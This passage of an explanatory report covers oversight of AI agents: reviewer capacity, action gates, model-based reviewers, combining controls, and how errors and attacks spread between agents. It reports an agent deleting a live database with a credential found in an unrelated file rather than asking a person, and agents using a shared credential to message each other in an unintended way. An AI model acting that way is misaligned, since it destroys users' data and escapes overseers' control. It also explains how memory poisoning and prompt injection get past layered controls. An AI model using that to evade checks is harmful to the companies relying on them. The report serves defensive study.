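If one person can review for six hours a day, escalating everything with the full screen takes 16 people. Escalating 5% takes most of one person's day. At 0.5%, the screens take under half an hour, but phoning a supplier about every request would still take more than one person. The real totals would probably be higher, because a few slow decisions can raise the average well above the median.

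Escalating every call can also be less safe than escalating a few. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 calls are harmful. If 16 people share all the calls, each gets 625 prompts, and at the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment they would stop about one of the 20. If the gate instead escalates 50 calls, including 15 of the harmful ones, a single reviewer who catches 17% of those 15 would stop two or three. That reviewer might catch more, since nearly a third of the requests would be harmful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of reviewers who tire, where the safest escalation rate is below 100%. But stopping two or three of the 20 is still a poor result, so the company also needs protection that doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention.

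### A deletion nobody approved

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. According to a report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of asking a person. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

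The agent used a credential it had found in an unrelated file. The credential was created for managing web domains, but it permitted any operation, and there was no confirmation step, according to *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, a page published by a security vendor.

An approval prompt might have prevented the deletion, but only if it had shown that the volume held live customer data. A developer who believed the agent was working in a test environment could easily have approved a prompt that read only "delete volume".

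### Alternatives to constant prompts

Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. It then applied its existing delay on dashboard deletions to all deletions. Customers now have 48 hours to undo any deletion, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

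A delay with a right to cancel works well for a deleted database, because its owner notices almost immediately, but less well for a fraudulent payment, which may go unnoticed until the real supplier complains weeks later. A company that holds payments to new accounts for a day also has to notify someone who can tell whether the account is genuine.

A sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside, removes the need for most approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9,280 of 10,000 actions in a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use ran inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes network rules that let its coding agent reach expected destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Sandboxes take work to maintain, because someone has to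 configure each new capability. They also can't contain actions that have to take effect outside, such as paying a supplier.

Spending limits, especially a daily cap, suit payments better than human approval does. A limit on single payments isn't enough, because a thief who hijacks a purchasing agent could split 48,000 euros into ten payments of 4,800 to stay under it.

Approving a whole plan gives a person one decision to make instead of dozens. For example, a finance director might approve 12 listed invoices, totalling 31,000 euros, for payment into registered accounts. The gate then has to block any payment that isn't on the list and require new approval if an account changes. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. But they may often reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because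 it is dangerous.

### Reviews by another model

A second model can also review actions in place of a person. Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast filter checks each call first, and the reviewer reasons at length only about the calls it flags. OpenAI's version reviews requests to leave the sandbox. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases, and only three reached a person.

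The developers have published these error rates:

| Developer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| OpenAI | Artificial actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Artificial prompt injection attacks | 0.7% |

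The 17% represents only nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. A similar reviewer might treat "keep our suppliers happy" as permission to make a payment to a new account. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the reviewer didn't check some file edits.

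Anthropic's reviewer also blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in real use. For the company with 50 agents, that would be about 40 wrongly blocked calls a day, although the agents could often find another way to do the work.

A tired person who checks commands after a model has reviewed them may catch few of the dangerous ones it missed. In the tester study, Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. But Anthropic cautions that its reviewer can't replace careful human review on high-stakes systems, and Trębacz and colleagues say that theirs doesn't guarantee security.

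### Loosening oversight with experience

A company can start with strict review and relax it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that Utah had approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments, with three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of them:

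1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a slightly different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly ones in the third. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes oral medicines and severe acne.

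To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Having no serious events among 100 patients is weak evidence of safety. If the treatments seriously harmed one patient in 200, there would still be about a 61% chance that none of the first 100 would be seriously harmed. Physicians also stop bad prescriptions for these patients, so a clean record partly reflects their work. Their disagreements with the AI are more informative, especially if someone examines how dangerous the AI's decision would have been in each case.

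Progress can be slow. Another Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, was still in its first stage after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

The company with the purchasing agent could use similar stages, approving the first 100 payments individually and later checking only a sample. But fraud differs from acne treatment because fraudsters adapt to a company's controls. A thousand correctly paid invoices are poor evidence that the agent would resist a clever fraud, so the company should keep the phone call for new accounts.

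### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

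The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest to this for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably fall outside it. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

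Utah sets its requirements for Nolla by contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the oversight methods in its proposal, and all parties must sign a written approval for any change. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

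## What happens when several controls judge the same action?

Authentication, a grounding check and an action gate can give different verdicts on the same payment, so a company has to decide how to combine them. When the purchasing agent tries to pay 48,000 euros into the new account from the email, authentication passes because the real agent is making the request. The grounding check accepts the amount but rejects the account because it differs from the one in the supplier register, and the action gate escalates the payment for the same reason.

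Authentication has to come first because the gate's rules depend on who is calling. In this case, both the gate and the grounding check reject the action. If the gate had no rule about accounts, only the grounding check would reject it, and that should still be enough to stop the money from being sent.

### Vetoes and weighted scores

A company could have each control give a score from 0 (reject) to 1 (approve), and let the payment through if the weighted total reaches a pass mark. Suppose authentication has a weight of 0.4, the other two have 0.3 each, and the pass mark is 0.7. If only the grounding check rejects the payment, the total is:

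0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7

The payment passes even though one control rejected it outright. If authentication had failed instead, the total would have been 0.6 and the payment would have stopped. With these weights, only authentication can stop a payment on its own, which the company may not have intended.

Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, gives the general condition. An action that one control has rejected can pass exactly when:

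pass mark ≤ sum of the weights − smallest weight

The right-hand side is the highest total an action can reach when the control with the smallest weight scores it zero. Here it is 0.7, so a pass mark of 0.75 would give all three controls a veto. But this works only if a rejection scores exactly zero. In Besanson's scoring, an escalation counts as 0.25, so a payment that the gate marks for escalation could score 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775 and pass without anyone reviewing it.

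Besanson also tried 264 combinations of weights and pass marks on three controls with five possible verdicts each. A veto rule would hold the action for 98 of the 125 possible sets of verdicts. The worst weighted score let the action through for 48 of those 98.

For hard requirements, it is safer to apply the most restrictive verdict. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes such a rule for agents' tool calls, under which a call runs only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) also requires every relevant check to finish without an error, so missing data can't count as approval. Weighted scores are useful for choosing among options that every control allows, such as three approved suppliers.

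False denials add up when each control has a veto. If each of three controls wrongly rejects 2% of legitimate payments, and their errors are independent, together they block about 5.9%. A single bad control can also block many legitimate actions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four fixed rules on a simulated airline's agent. The cancellation rule was right all 161 times it blocked something, while another rule was right only 5% of the time. A company should measure a control's false denials before giving it a veto.

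### When one control corrects the action

Some controls correct an action instead of rejecting it. Besanson's main result is that a correction makes the other controls' earlier verdicts stale, so every control has to judge the corrected action.

Suppose the purchasing agent may spend up to 10,000 euros per order. It drafts an order for 1,000 units at an outdated price of 9 euros each, and the control that checks evidence replaces that price with the current one of 11 euros.

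| | Price per unit | Order value | Within the 10,000 euro limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order | 9 euros | 9,000 euros | Yes |
| Corrected order | 11 euros | 11,000 euros | No |

If all the controls judge only the draft, the spending control approves 9,000 euros and the company then places an order for 11,000. Conversely, if the outdated price is 11 euros and the current one is 9, the spending control holds an order that the company could afford.

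Besanson's remedy has four steps:

1. The evidence control judges the action and makes any correction.
2. Software recalculates everything that depends on the corrected value, such as the order value.
3. Every control judges the corrected action, including the one that corrected it.
4. The most restrictive of these new verdicts wins.

Besanson tested this on public retail data with artificial errors. In one run of 10,164 decisions, judging each order once let 239 orders exceed the limit. With the four steps, no executed order broke any control's rules in that run or in 29 others. Besanson deliberately set the limit between the wrong and the corrected order values, so the 239 doesn't measure how often orders would exceed the limit at a real company.

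Two corrections can also interfere with each other. Besanson combined the price correction with one that reduces an order until it fits the budgets for cost and carbon emissions. In one example, the agent orders 10 units at a recorded price of 5, but the true price is 10 and the cost budget is 60. If the price correction runs first, the order is then reduced to 5 units for 50. If the budget correction runs first, it changes nothing because 10 units appear to cost 50, and the price correction then raises the total to 100.

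Besanson tested 243 combinations of five inputs, with three values for each, and the sequence of the corrections mattered in 86 of them. That proportion depends on the values chosen, but the example shows that a company needs a fixed sequence. It makes sense to correct the facts before fitting a purchase order to a budget. A final round of checks would stop the purchase order for 100 units, but the company would also lose the 5 it could have afforded.

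Besanson's theorem is that, with the four steps, an action runs only if every control accepts it at that moment. It depends on seven assumptions:

- Each control always gives the same verdict on the same action, evidence and circumstances.
- The number of corrections is limited.
- Making the evidence correction twice has the same effect as making it once.
- The replacement value satisfies the evidence control.
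- Software recalculates every value that depends on a correction.
- Every relevant control judges the final action.
- Nothing relevant changes between the final verdicts and the action.

A grounding check that uses a language model may break the first assumption, because the model can give different answers to the same question. The last assumption is also hard to guarantee. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found 17 published security flaws of this general kind, all since repaired, in three agent products. In 12, an approval didn't cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts had changed, for example after someone had rewritten the approved script.

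The remedy, as with execution grants, is a final check in the same step as the action. Santos-Grueiro adds that the evidence has to belong together. Suppose the finance director approves an invoice, then approves a corrected version from the supplier, but later withdraws the second approval. If a gate separately checks whether any approval is still valid and whether the director approved the current version, both checks pass, although no valid approval covers the current invoice.

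A person's approval can go stale in the same way. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a user confirmed a flight booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent silently tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. Blocking an identical retry is annoying, but an agent may also change the details when it retries.

### What each layer adds

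Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, measured how much protection each control adds to the others. They generated 2,000 artificial requests: 1,093 attacks from eight families, 555 legitimate requests, and 352 requests that were harmless in intent but should be denied because they broke an access rule.

They ran the requests through six configurations. A tenant, in the table, is one of several organisations that share a system.

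| Configuration | Attacks blocked (of 1,093) | Average over ten sets of requests | Legitimate requests denied (of 555) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on which tools and data each role may use | 737 (67.4%) | 70.5% | 0 |
| Role rules, plus a ban on reaching another tenant's data | 790 (72.3%) | 74.3% | 0 |
| Full policy: also a minimum trust score for delegated requests and a risk threshold | 815 (74.6%) | 76.7% | 26 (4.7%) |
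| Full policy and signed credentials | 823 (75.3%) | 77.5% | 26 (4.7%) |
| Full policy and attestation of the software | 823 (75.3%) | 77.5% | 26 (4.7%) |
| Everything, plus a signed log entry for each decision | 823 (75.3%) | 77.5% | 26 (4.7%) |

On average, the full policy blocked 6.2 percentage points more attacks than the role rules. Most of this gain came from the tenant rule, which any well-configured access list could include. The trust and risk rules added 2.3 points and denied about 4% of legitimate requests. In the main set, 20 of the 26 false denials were delegated requests whose trust scores were too low, and the other six exceeded the risk threshold.

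Signed credentials and attestation each stopped the same eight attacks that the policy had missed. These attacks used forged or borrowed credentials but an ordinary role, tool and tenant, so no policy rule applied. The two checks performed identically because every attack with a bad credential also came from tampered software. Ali and colleagues then assigned bad credentials and tampered software independently over ten sets of requests. Of the 92 attacks that passed the policy, signatures caught 61, attestation caught 58, and the two together caught all of them.

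Signatures added little because the policy had already blocked 93 of the 101 attacks with compromised credentials. If Ali and colleagues had added signatures first, they would have credited signatures with blocking all 101, so the small gain doesn't mean that authentication is unimportant.

The measured effect of removing a layer also depends on how researchers remove it. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) switched off one stage of a gateway that screened 25,000 prompts. This changed 674 decisions when the gateway treated that stage's prompts as allowed, 135 when it left them unresolved, and 12 when it used its normal backup rule, although the stage's own answers could affect at most 152 decisions.

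None of the six configurations includes a grounding check, so this study covers only two of the three controls in the payment example.

### Where to set the risk threshold

In Ali and colleagues' full design, an action runs only if the credential, the policy rules and the attestation all pass and the risk score doesn't exceed a threshold. The risk score is a weighted sum, but it is safer than the one in the earlier example because it can block an action without being able to override another control's rejection:

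risk = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 0.20 × 100 × (1 − trust)

Each risk runs from 0 to 100, and trust runs from 0 to 1. Prompt risk measures how suspicious the request looks, together with the material the agent has read. User risk measures how unusual the user's behaviour is, and compliance risk depends on how sensitive the data is. For a request with a prompt risk of 90, a user risk of 60, a compliance risk of 80 and a trust of 0.7, the score is 31.5 + 15 + 16 + 6 = 68.5. The request passes if the threshold is 75 but fails if it is 60.

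| Threshold | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 40 | 98.0% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

Ali and colleagues used a threshold of 75, the strictest setting they tested that kept false denials below 5%. Lowering it to 60 would block 92 more attacks and deny 77 more legitimate requests. They conclude that an operator should choose a lower threshold if one successful attack is worse than about 0.84 false denials.

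That trade-off is misleading for most companies, because the test had about two attacks for every legitimate request. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 calls a day and 20 are harmful. At the rates in the table, lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 would stop fewer than two more attacks a day but deny nearly 1,400 more legitimate calls, or about 800 for each additional attack stopped. A company could reasonably accept this for large payments but not for looking up contracts. Ali and colleagues also suggest a stricter threshold for tools that change something.

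### Why memory poisoning got through

With every layer switched on, about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded:

| Attack family | Succeeded |
|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 84 of 145 (57.9%) |
| Policy conflict (exploiting contradictory rules) | 37 of 77 (48.1%) |
| Prompt injection | 96 of 206 (46.6%) |
| Tool abuse | 40 of 192 (20.8%) |
| Data theft | 13 of 130 (10.0%) |
| Privilege escalation, compromised credentials and access to other tenants | 0 of 343 |

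In a memory poisoning attack, an email in May might lead the intake agent to store a false note that a supplier has changed banks. When the purchasing agent uses the note in July, the request comes from the real agent, through a permitted tool, for its own company. Signatures, attestation and rules about roles therefore don't block it.

Only the risk score could catch most of these requests, and its weights make that difficult. Even if prompt risk and compliance risk are both 100 and trust is as low as 0.65, the minimum for delegated requests, the score is only 62 before user risk is added. User risk would have to exceed 52 to push the score past 75, and in this test user risk was a random number. Only 2.7% of all the attacks scored above 75.

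Adding more controls doesn't help if none of them examines the agent's memory. Besanson points out that a combination of controls detects only what at least one of them detects. Agents don't usually examine their memories either. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), they retrieve memories by similarity to the current task and never check whether to trust them.

A poisoned memory can also do harm without containing a hidden instruction for a scanner to find. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), false statements that made up 1.2% of an agent's memory reduced its accuracy on a standard test from 85% to 30%. Adding points for a trustworthy origin to each memory's similarity score didn't work at any setting. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) recommends using the lower of two trust scores, one for a memory's origin and one for its content. A low score on either then works like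 a veto, so confident wording can't make up for a dubious origin.

Corrections can spread false information as well. Besanson's evidence control replaces bad values with ones it accepted earlier, and some of those had errors it couldn't detect. In simulations of daily orders, about 15 corrections per run used such a value. Requiring three consistent readings before trusting a value reduced this to 0.2 per run.

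A rule that checks the account against the supplier register would still stop the supplier payment, because the poisoned note isn't in the register. But this protection fails if an agent can copy its memories into the register.

### Replayed attacks and live agents

Ali and colleagues also built a gateway for AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces. The gateway has two rules. Any recipient, account or other destination must appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory. High-risk actions, such as deleting a file or changing a password, also need a matching word in the user's request.

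They replayed the tool calls that AgentDojo lists for completing each user task and each attack, rather than running a live agent. This simulates an agent that obeys the attacker completely.

| Workplace | Attacker goals blocked | User tasks unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 238 of 240 | 40 of 40 |
| Travel | 79 of 120 | 20 of 20 |
| Banking | 143 of 144 | 15 of 16 |
| Slack | 63 of 84 | 16 of 21 |
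| Total | 523 of 588 (88.9%) | 91 of 97 (93.8%) |

The gateway did well against attacks that needed a new destination, but it missed attacks that worked through content, such as a phishing link sent to a real colleague or a hotel review that the attacker wanted posted. Five of the six blocked user tasks involved inviting someone whose email address the agent had found on a web page.

The total leaves out 361 of the 949 combinations of a user task and an attack. AgentDojo lists no calls for 340 of them, and the other 21 only visit a web page. An attack counted as blocked if the gateway denied any one of its listed calls, although an attacker might reach the same goal another way. The directory came from AgentDojo's data as it was before any attack, while a real company's directory may already contain a fraudster's entry.

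The 2,000 artificial requests have a more basic limitation, because Ali and colleagues chose the attributes that identify each attack family and also wrote the rules that look for them. The results therefore show whether the rules work as designed, but not how often real attacks would succeed. The requests also contain no natural language or multi-step attacks.

Replay can't show what an agent does after a denial. Sankar and colleagues tested this with five live models on simulated customer service tasks. The models made 983 blocked calls when they received a plain refusal and 719 when the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint. They met the missing requirement and completed the action for 5.5% of denied actions with a plain refusal and 9.1% with an explanation.

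Blocking a call can also improve an agent's work. In Reddy and colleagues' airline test, the four rules raised the share of tasks GPT-4o mini completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0% by stopping changes that would have ruined the booking.

Live tests also reveal harm that doesn't involve a tool call. Sankar and colleagues ran a second benchmark in which some attackers only wanted the agent to write something harmful. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded 41.0% of the time without the gate and 30.2% with it.

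### How much delay the controls add

Controls that use ordinary code are fast. In Ali and colleagues' test, the full policy took about half a microsecond per request, and verifying a signature took 0.067 milliseconds. Signing a log entry for every decision raised the median time for the whole set of controls to about 0.1 milliseconds. These times exclude network time. Santos-Grueiro's final check of authority added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds.

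Controls that call a language model are thousands of times slower than controls that don't. The prompt injection detector in *CAITLYN* (2026) makes two model calls per inspection, which take about 5.2 seconds and cost a tenth of a cent. In *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that uses extra model calls to trace why an agent proposed an action increased the time for a whole task from 11–14 seconds to 32–41 seconds. Designs that isolate untrusted data, such as CaMeL, took ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent.

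For a company with 10,000 calls a day, a 5.2-second check on each call would cost about 10 dollars a day but add more than 14 hours of waiting across all its agents. The company can avoid much of this wait by running the fast controls first, since one rejection is enough to stop an action, and by running the slow ones only on consequential actions. If a control corrects the action, the slow checks have to run again, but another five seconds matters little for a 48,000 euro payment.

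## How do shared controls stop harm from passing between agents?

A gate that judges one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence, because the harm may come from how several agents' actions fit together. For the company with the three agents, this can happen in at least four ways:

- One agent's unsupported claim becomes another's evidence. The contract agent misreads a price, and the purchasing agent cites the contract agent's report as its source.
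- A hijacked agent instructs its peers. A malicious email takes over the intake agent, which then asks the purchasing agent to pay.
- Permissions combine. If one agent can read salaries and another can email customers, together they can email salaries to customers.
- Small actions add up. Ten purchasing agents each pay a dishonest supplier 4,800 euros, and every payment is below the 10,000 euro limit.

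The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals get in each other's way; conflict, where their goals clash; and collusion, where they cooperate at someone else's expense. It also lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Authentication, grounding checks and action gates mainly help with network effects and security. They would do little about collusion between pricing algorithms, as in the paper's example of German petrol stations, because each price change could come from an authenticated program, use accurate data and stay within the owner's limits.

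### How errors grow in different teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of team structures. It covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, with tasks that included financial analysis, web research and software repair. Every structure had the same tools and total computing budget.

| Team structure | Tasks completed | Failure rate compared with one agent | Extra work from coordination failures |
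|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, with their outputs joined at the end | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| A coordinator that directs the others | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| A coordinator, plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation coordination failures caused. It does not mean that the agents gave 17.2 times as many wrong answers. The failure rates in the third column, calculated from the average completion rates, hardly differ, and Kim and colleagues put the increase at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The type of task mattered much more. A coordinator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because several agents could research different parts at once, but lowered it on a planning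 game from 56.8% to 28.2%.

These figures measure whether teams finish their tasks, not whether a particular false claim spreads. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked one such claim in *From Spark to Fire* by planting an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of six popular frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in teams with a reviewer. Models tend to trust their instructions, so an ordinary mistake would probably spread less.

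How far a false claim spread also depended on where it started. In one framework, a false claim from the coordinator reached all the agents, while one from an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of them. A coordinator can catch the workers' errors, but it also sends its own errors to every agent.

Xie and colleagues model the spread much like an infection. If each peer that holds a false claim has probability β of passing it on in a round of messages, and k peers hold it, then:

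chance of adopting the claim = 1 − (1 − β)^k

For teams in which all the agents message each other, the best estimate of β, the probability that an agent adopts a claim after hearing it from one peer, was 0.37. At that rate, an agent that hears the claim from three peers adopts it 75% of the time. The three messages look like confirmation even if they all come from the same misread invoice.

In the model, a new false claim tends to spread if β × ρ > δ, where δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round and ρ measures how connected the team is. If all n agents message each other, ρ is n − 1. With the estimated δ of 0.025, filtering alone would stop the spread in a team of five only if it cut β from 37% to about 0.6%. Xie and colleagues caution that this condition is a rough guide, not a calibrated prediction. Still, it suggests that a team needs a way to correct claims agents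 have already accepted, as well as a filter for new ones.

Errors don't always grow as they pass between agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents may have removed some correct facts along with the errors.

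These agents had two advantages. Each received the original question as well as all the earlier answers, and the models had learned a lot about photosynthesis in training. No model learns a supplier's account number in training. If the contract agent gets the number wrong, the purchasing agent can correct it only by checking the contract or the supplier register.

### Grounding checks at each handover

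A company could check the agents' work once, at the end, or every time one agent passes it to another. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) compares the two approaches on a chain of four agents. The first takes figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews it without access to the filings. In the paper's example, the first agent gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates an 8.3% rise, the third blames supply chain disruptions, and the fourth approves the analysis.

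They planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output, across 140 questions:

| Where the check ran | Wrong figures that survived | Reports free of them |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| At each of the three handovers | 16.2% | 68.6% |

The comparison somewhat understates the value of the final check, which could flag an error but not correct it. The check would help more at a company that held back flagged reports. It also had the correct figures to compare against, which is much easier than searching a contract. But a separate test without the correct figures had a similar result. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output and only 50.9% in the final report. A wrong cost figure is easier to recognise before another agent has turned it into a percentage and a third has explained it.

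The check at the first handover caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. Three independent checks with the same individual catch rates would have caught about 89%. Running the same check three times mostly finds the same errors, so a company that can run only one should put it at the first handover.

Correction was less reliable than detection. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check intervened, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but didn't insert the right one. For a payment this is fairly safe, because a gate can deny a request with no amount. The checks may also have made the reports less coherent. Those reports were rated 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for reports with the final check and 4.16 for reports with no check. The final check doesn't change the reports, so it can't have raised their rating from 4.16 to 4.44, and chance could therefore explain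 much of the gap between 3.93 and 4.44.

Xie and colleagues tested a more elaborate version that works on any message between agents. Software splits the message into claims and compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that the record supports and returns contradicted ones to the sender with the evidence. A company can have the software forward the remaining claims with a warning, investigate only those from influential agents such as coordinators, or investigate them all.

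| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens (pieces of text processed) per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Claim checks, uncertain claims forwarded with a warning | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim checks, influential agents' uncertain claims investigated | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
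| Claim checks, all uncertain claims investigated | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

Investigating every uncertain claim used nearly twice the resources of investigating only those from influential agents, and improved results by one or two percentage points. Blocking whole messages stopped many false claims but usually left the team unable to finish. The checks had to be enforced to work. When Xie and colleagues kept them but switched off the blocking, only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, about the same as with no defence. The investigations relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, so a company with patchy records should expect worse results.

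When several agents do the same task, software can also compare their answers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes choosing the answer most similar in meaning to a large share of the others. The method withstood all the attacks the researchers tested, including ones designed to defeat it, while attacks on existing methods succeeded up to 100% of the time. But it relies on most of the agents being honest. If one forged contract fools all of them, the chosen answer will be wrong. Agents built on similar models may also make the same mistake without an attacker.

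### Authenticated messages

The message "the finance director has approved this" may come from the director's assistant, from a hijacked intake agent or from an outsider. If every agent signs its messages, the purchasing agent's program can at least identify the sender and detect any changes made on the way.

The company can then limit what each sender may ask for. The intake agent might be allowed to submit only an invoice number and an amount. The purchasing agent's program would reject anything else, such as a bank account or an instruction to pay, however persuasive the wording. This matters because agents defer to apparent authority. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a false claim in a plain message rarely affected the final result, but in five of the six frameworks, one presented as company policy usually did.

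Signatures don't stop a hijacked agent from sending false information in the permitted form. They also help less when a request passes through several agents. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Agentic AI* that Agent2Agent, a widely used protocol for communication between agents, doesn't carry identity from one delegation to the next, so each agent knows only its immediate caller. Agents also describe their own abilities without independent proof, so a malicious agent could claim a skill to receive sensitive work. Signed delegation chains, in which each agent can pass on no more authority than it received, would fix the identity problem, but the protocol leaves such measures optional.

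Checks on messages also protect only the channels they cover. Before a security incident in July 2026, agents at OpenAI used a shared credential to exchange messages in a way the company hadn't intended. OpenAI later removed the credential from new research workloads.

### OpenAgentFlow and the payroll leak

Some leaks involve no false claim and no hijacked agent. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, describe one that takes three ordinary steps:

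1. An accounting agent reads payroll data, which is part of its job.
2. A finance agent uses the data in a budget report.
3. A sales agent emails the report to a customer.

The sales agent may have no information showing that the report contains salaries. A gate that receives only the email can't recognise the leak, because the email shows a permitted agent sending a normal attachment to a known customer. The gate also needs a record of what the accounting agent read earlier.

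OpenAgentFlow puts a shared gate just before any action takes effect. It converts each action into a common record, whether the agent clicks a button on a screen, calls a tool or contacts a service directly. For the sales agent's email, the record might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Session | Budget report, run 77 |
| Agent | Sales agent |
| Channel | Tool call |
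| Action type | Send |
| Target | A customer's email address |
| Content | The report, including "Marketing lead: 71,400" |
| Provenance | The payroll service returned 71,400 at 10:02 |
| Other context | The sales agent's permissions |
| Time | 11:40 |

The gate also keeps a history of the session outside the agents. When the payroll service returns a salary, software around that service records the value and its source. If the same value later appears in an email, the gate can trace it back to the payroll service, even though different agents handled the salary and the email. The gate doesn't rely on agents to report where a value came from, since a hijacked agent could report a false source.

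Each action then goes through up to four stages:

1. Fixed rules check the agent's permissions, the target and the type of action. They can settle the matter or require a further review.
2. The gate looks for sensitive values in the content, including values from the session history, and applies rules about where each kind may go.
3. A small language model assesses actions that the first two stages haven't settled.
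4. A larger model decides the cases that remain uncertain or need a review.

The gate can allow, deny or rewrite an action, and the last two stages can also escalate it. An agent can still take some actions after reading sensitive data. In one test, an agent looked up a contact and tried to put the phone number in a calendar entry. The gate removed the number and allowed the entry, but it kept the number in its history and later blocked an alarm label that contained it.

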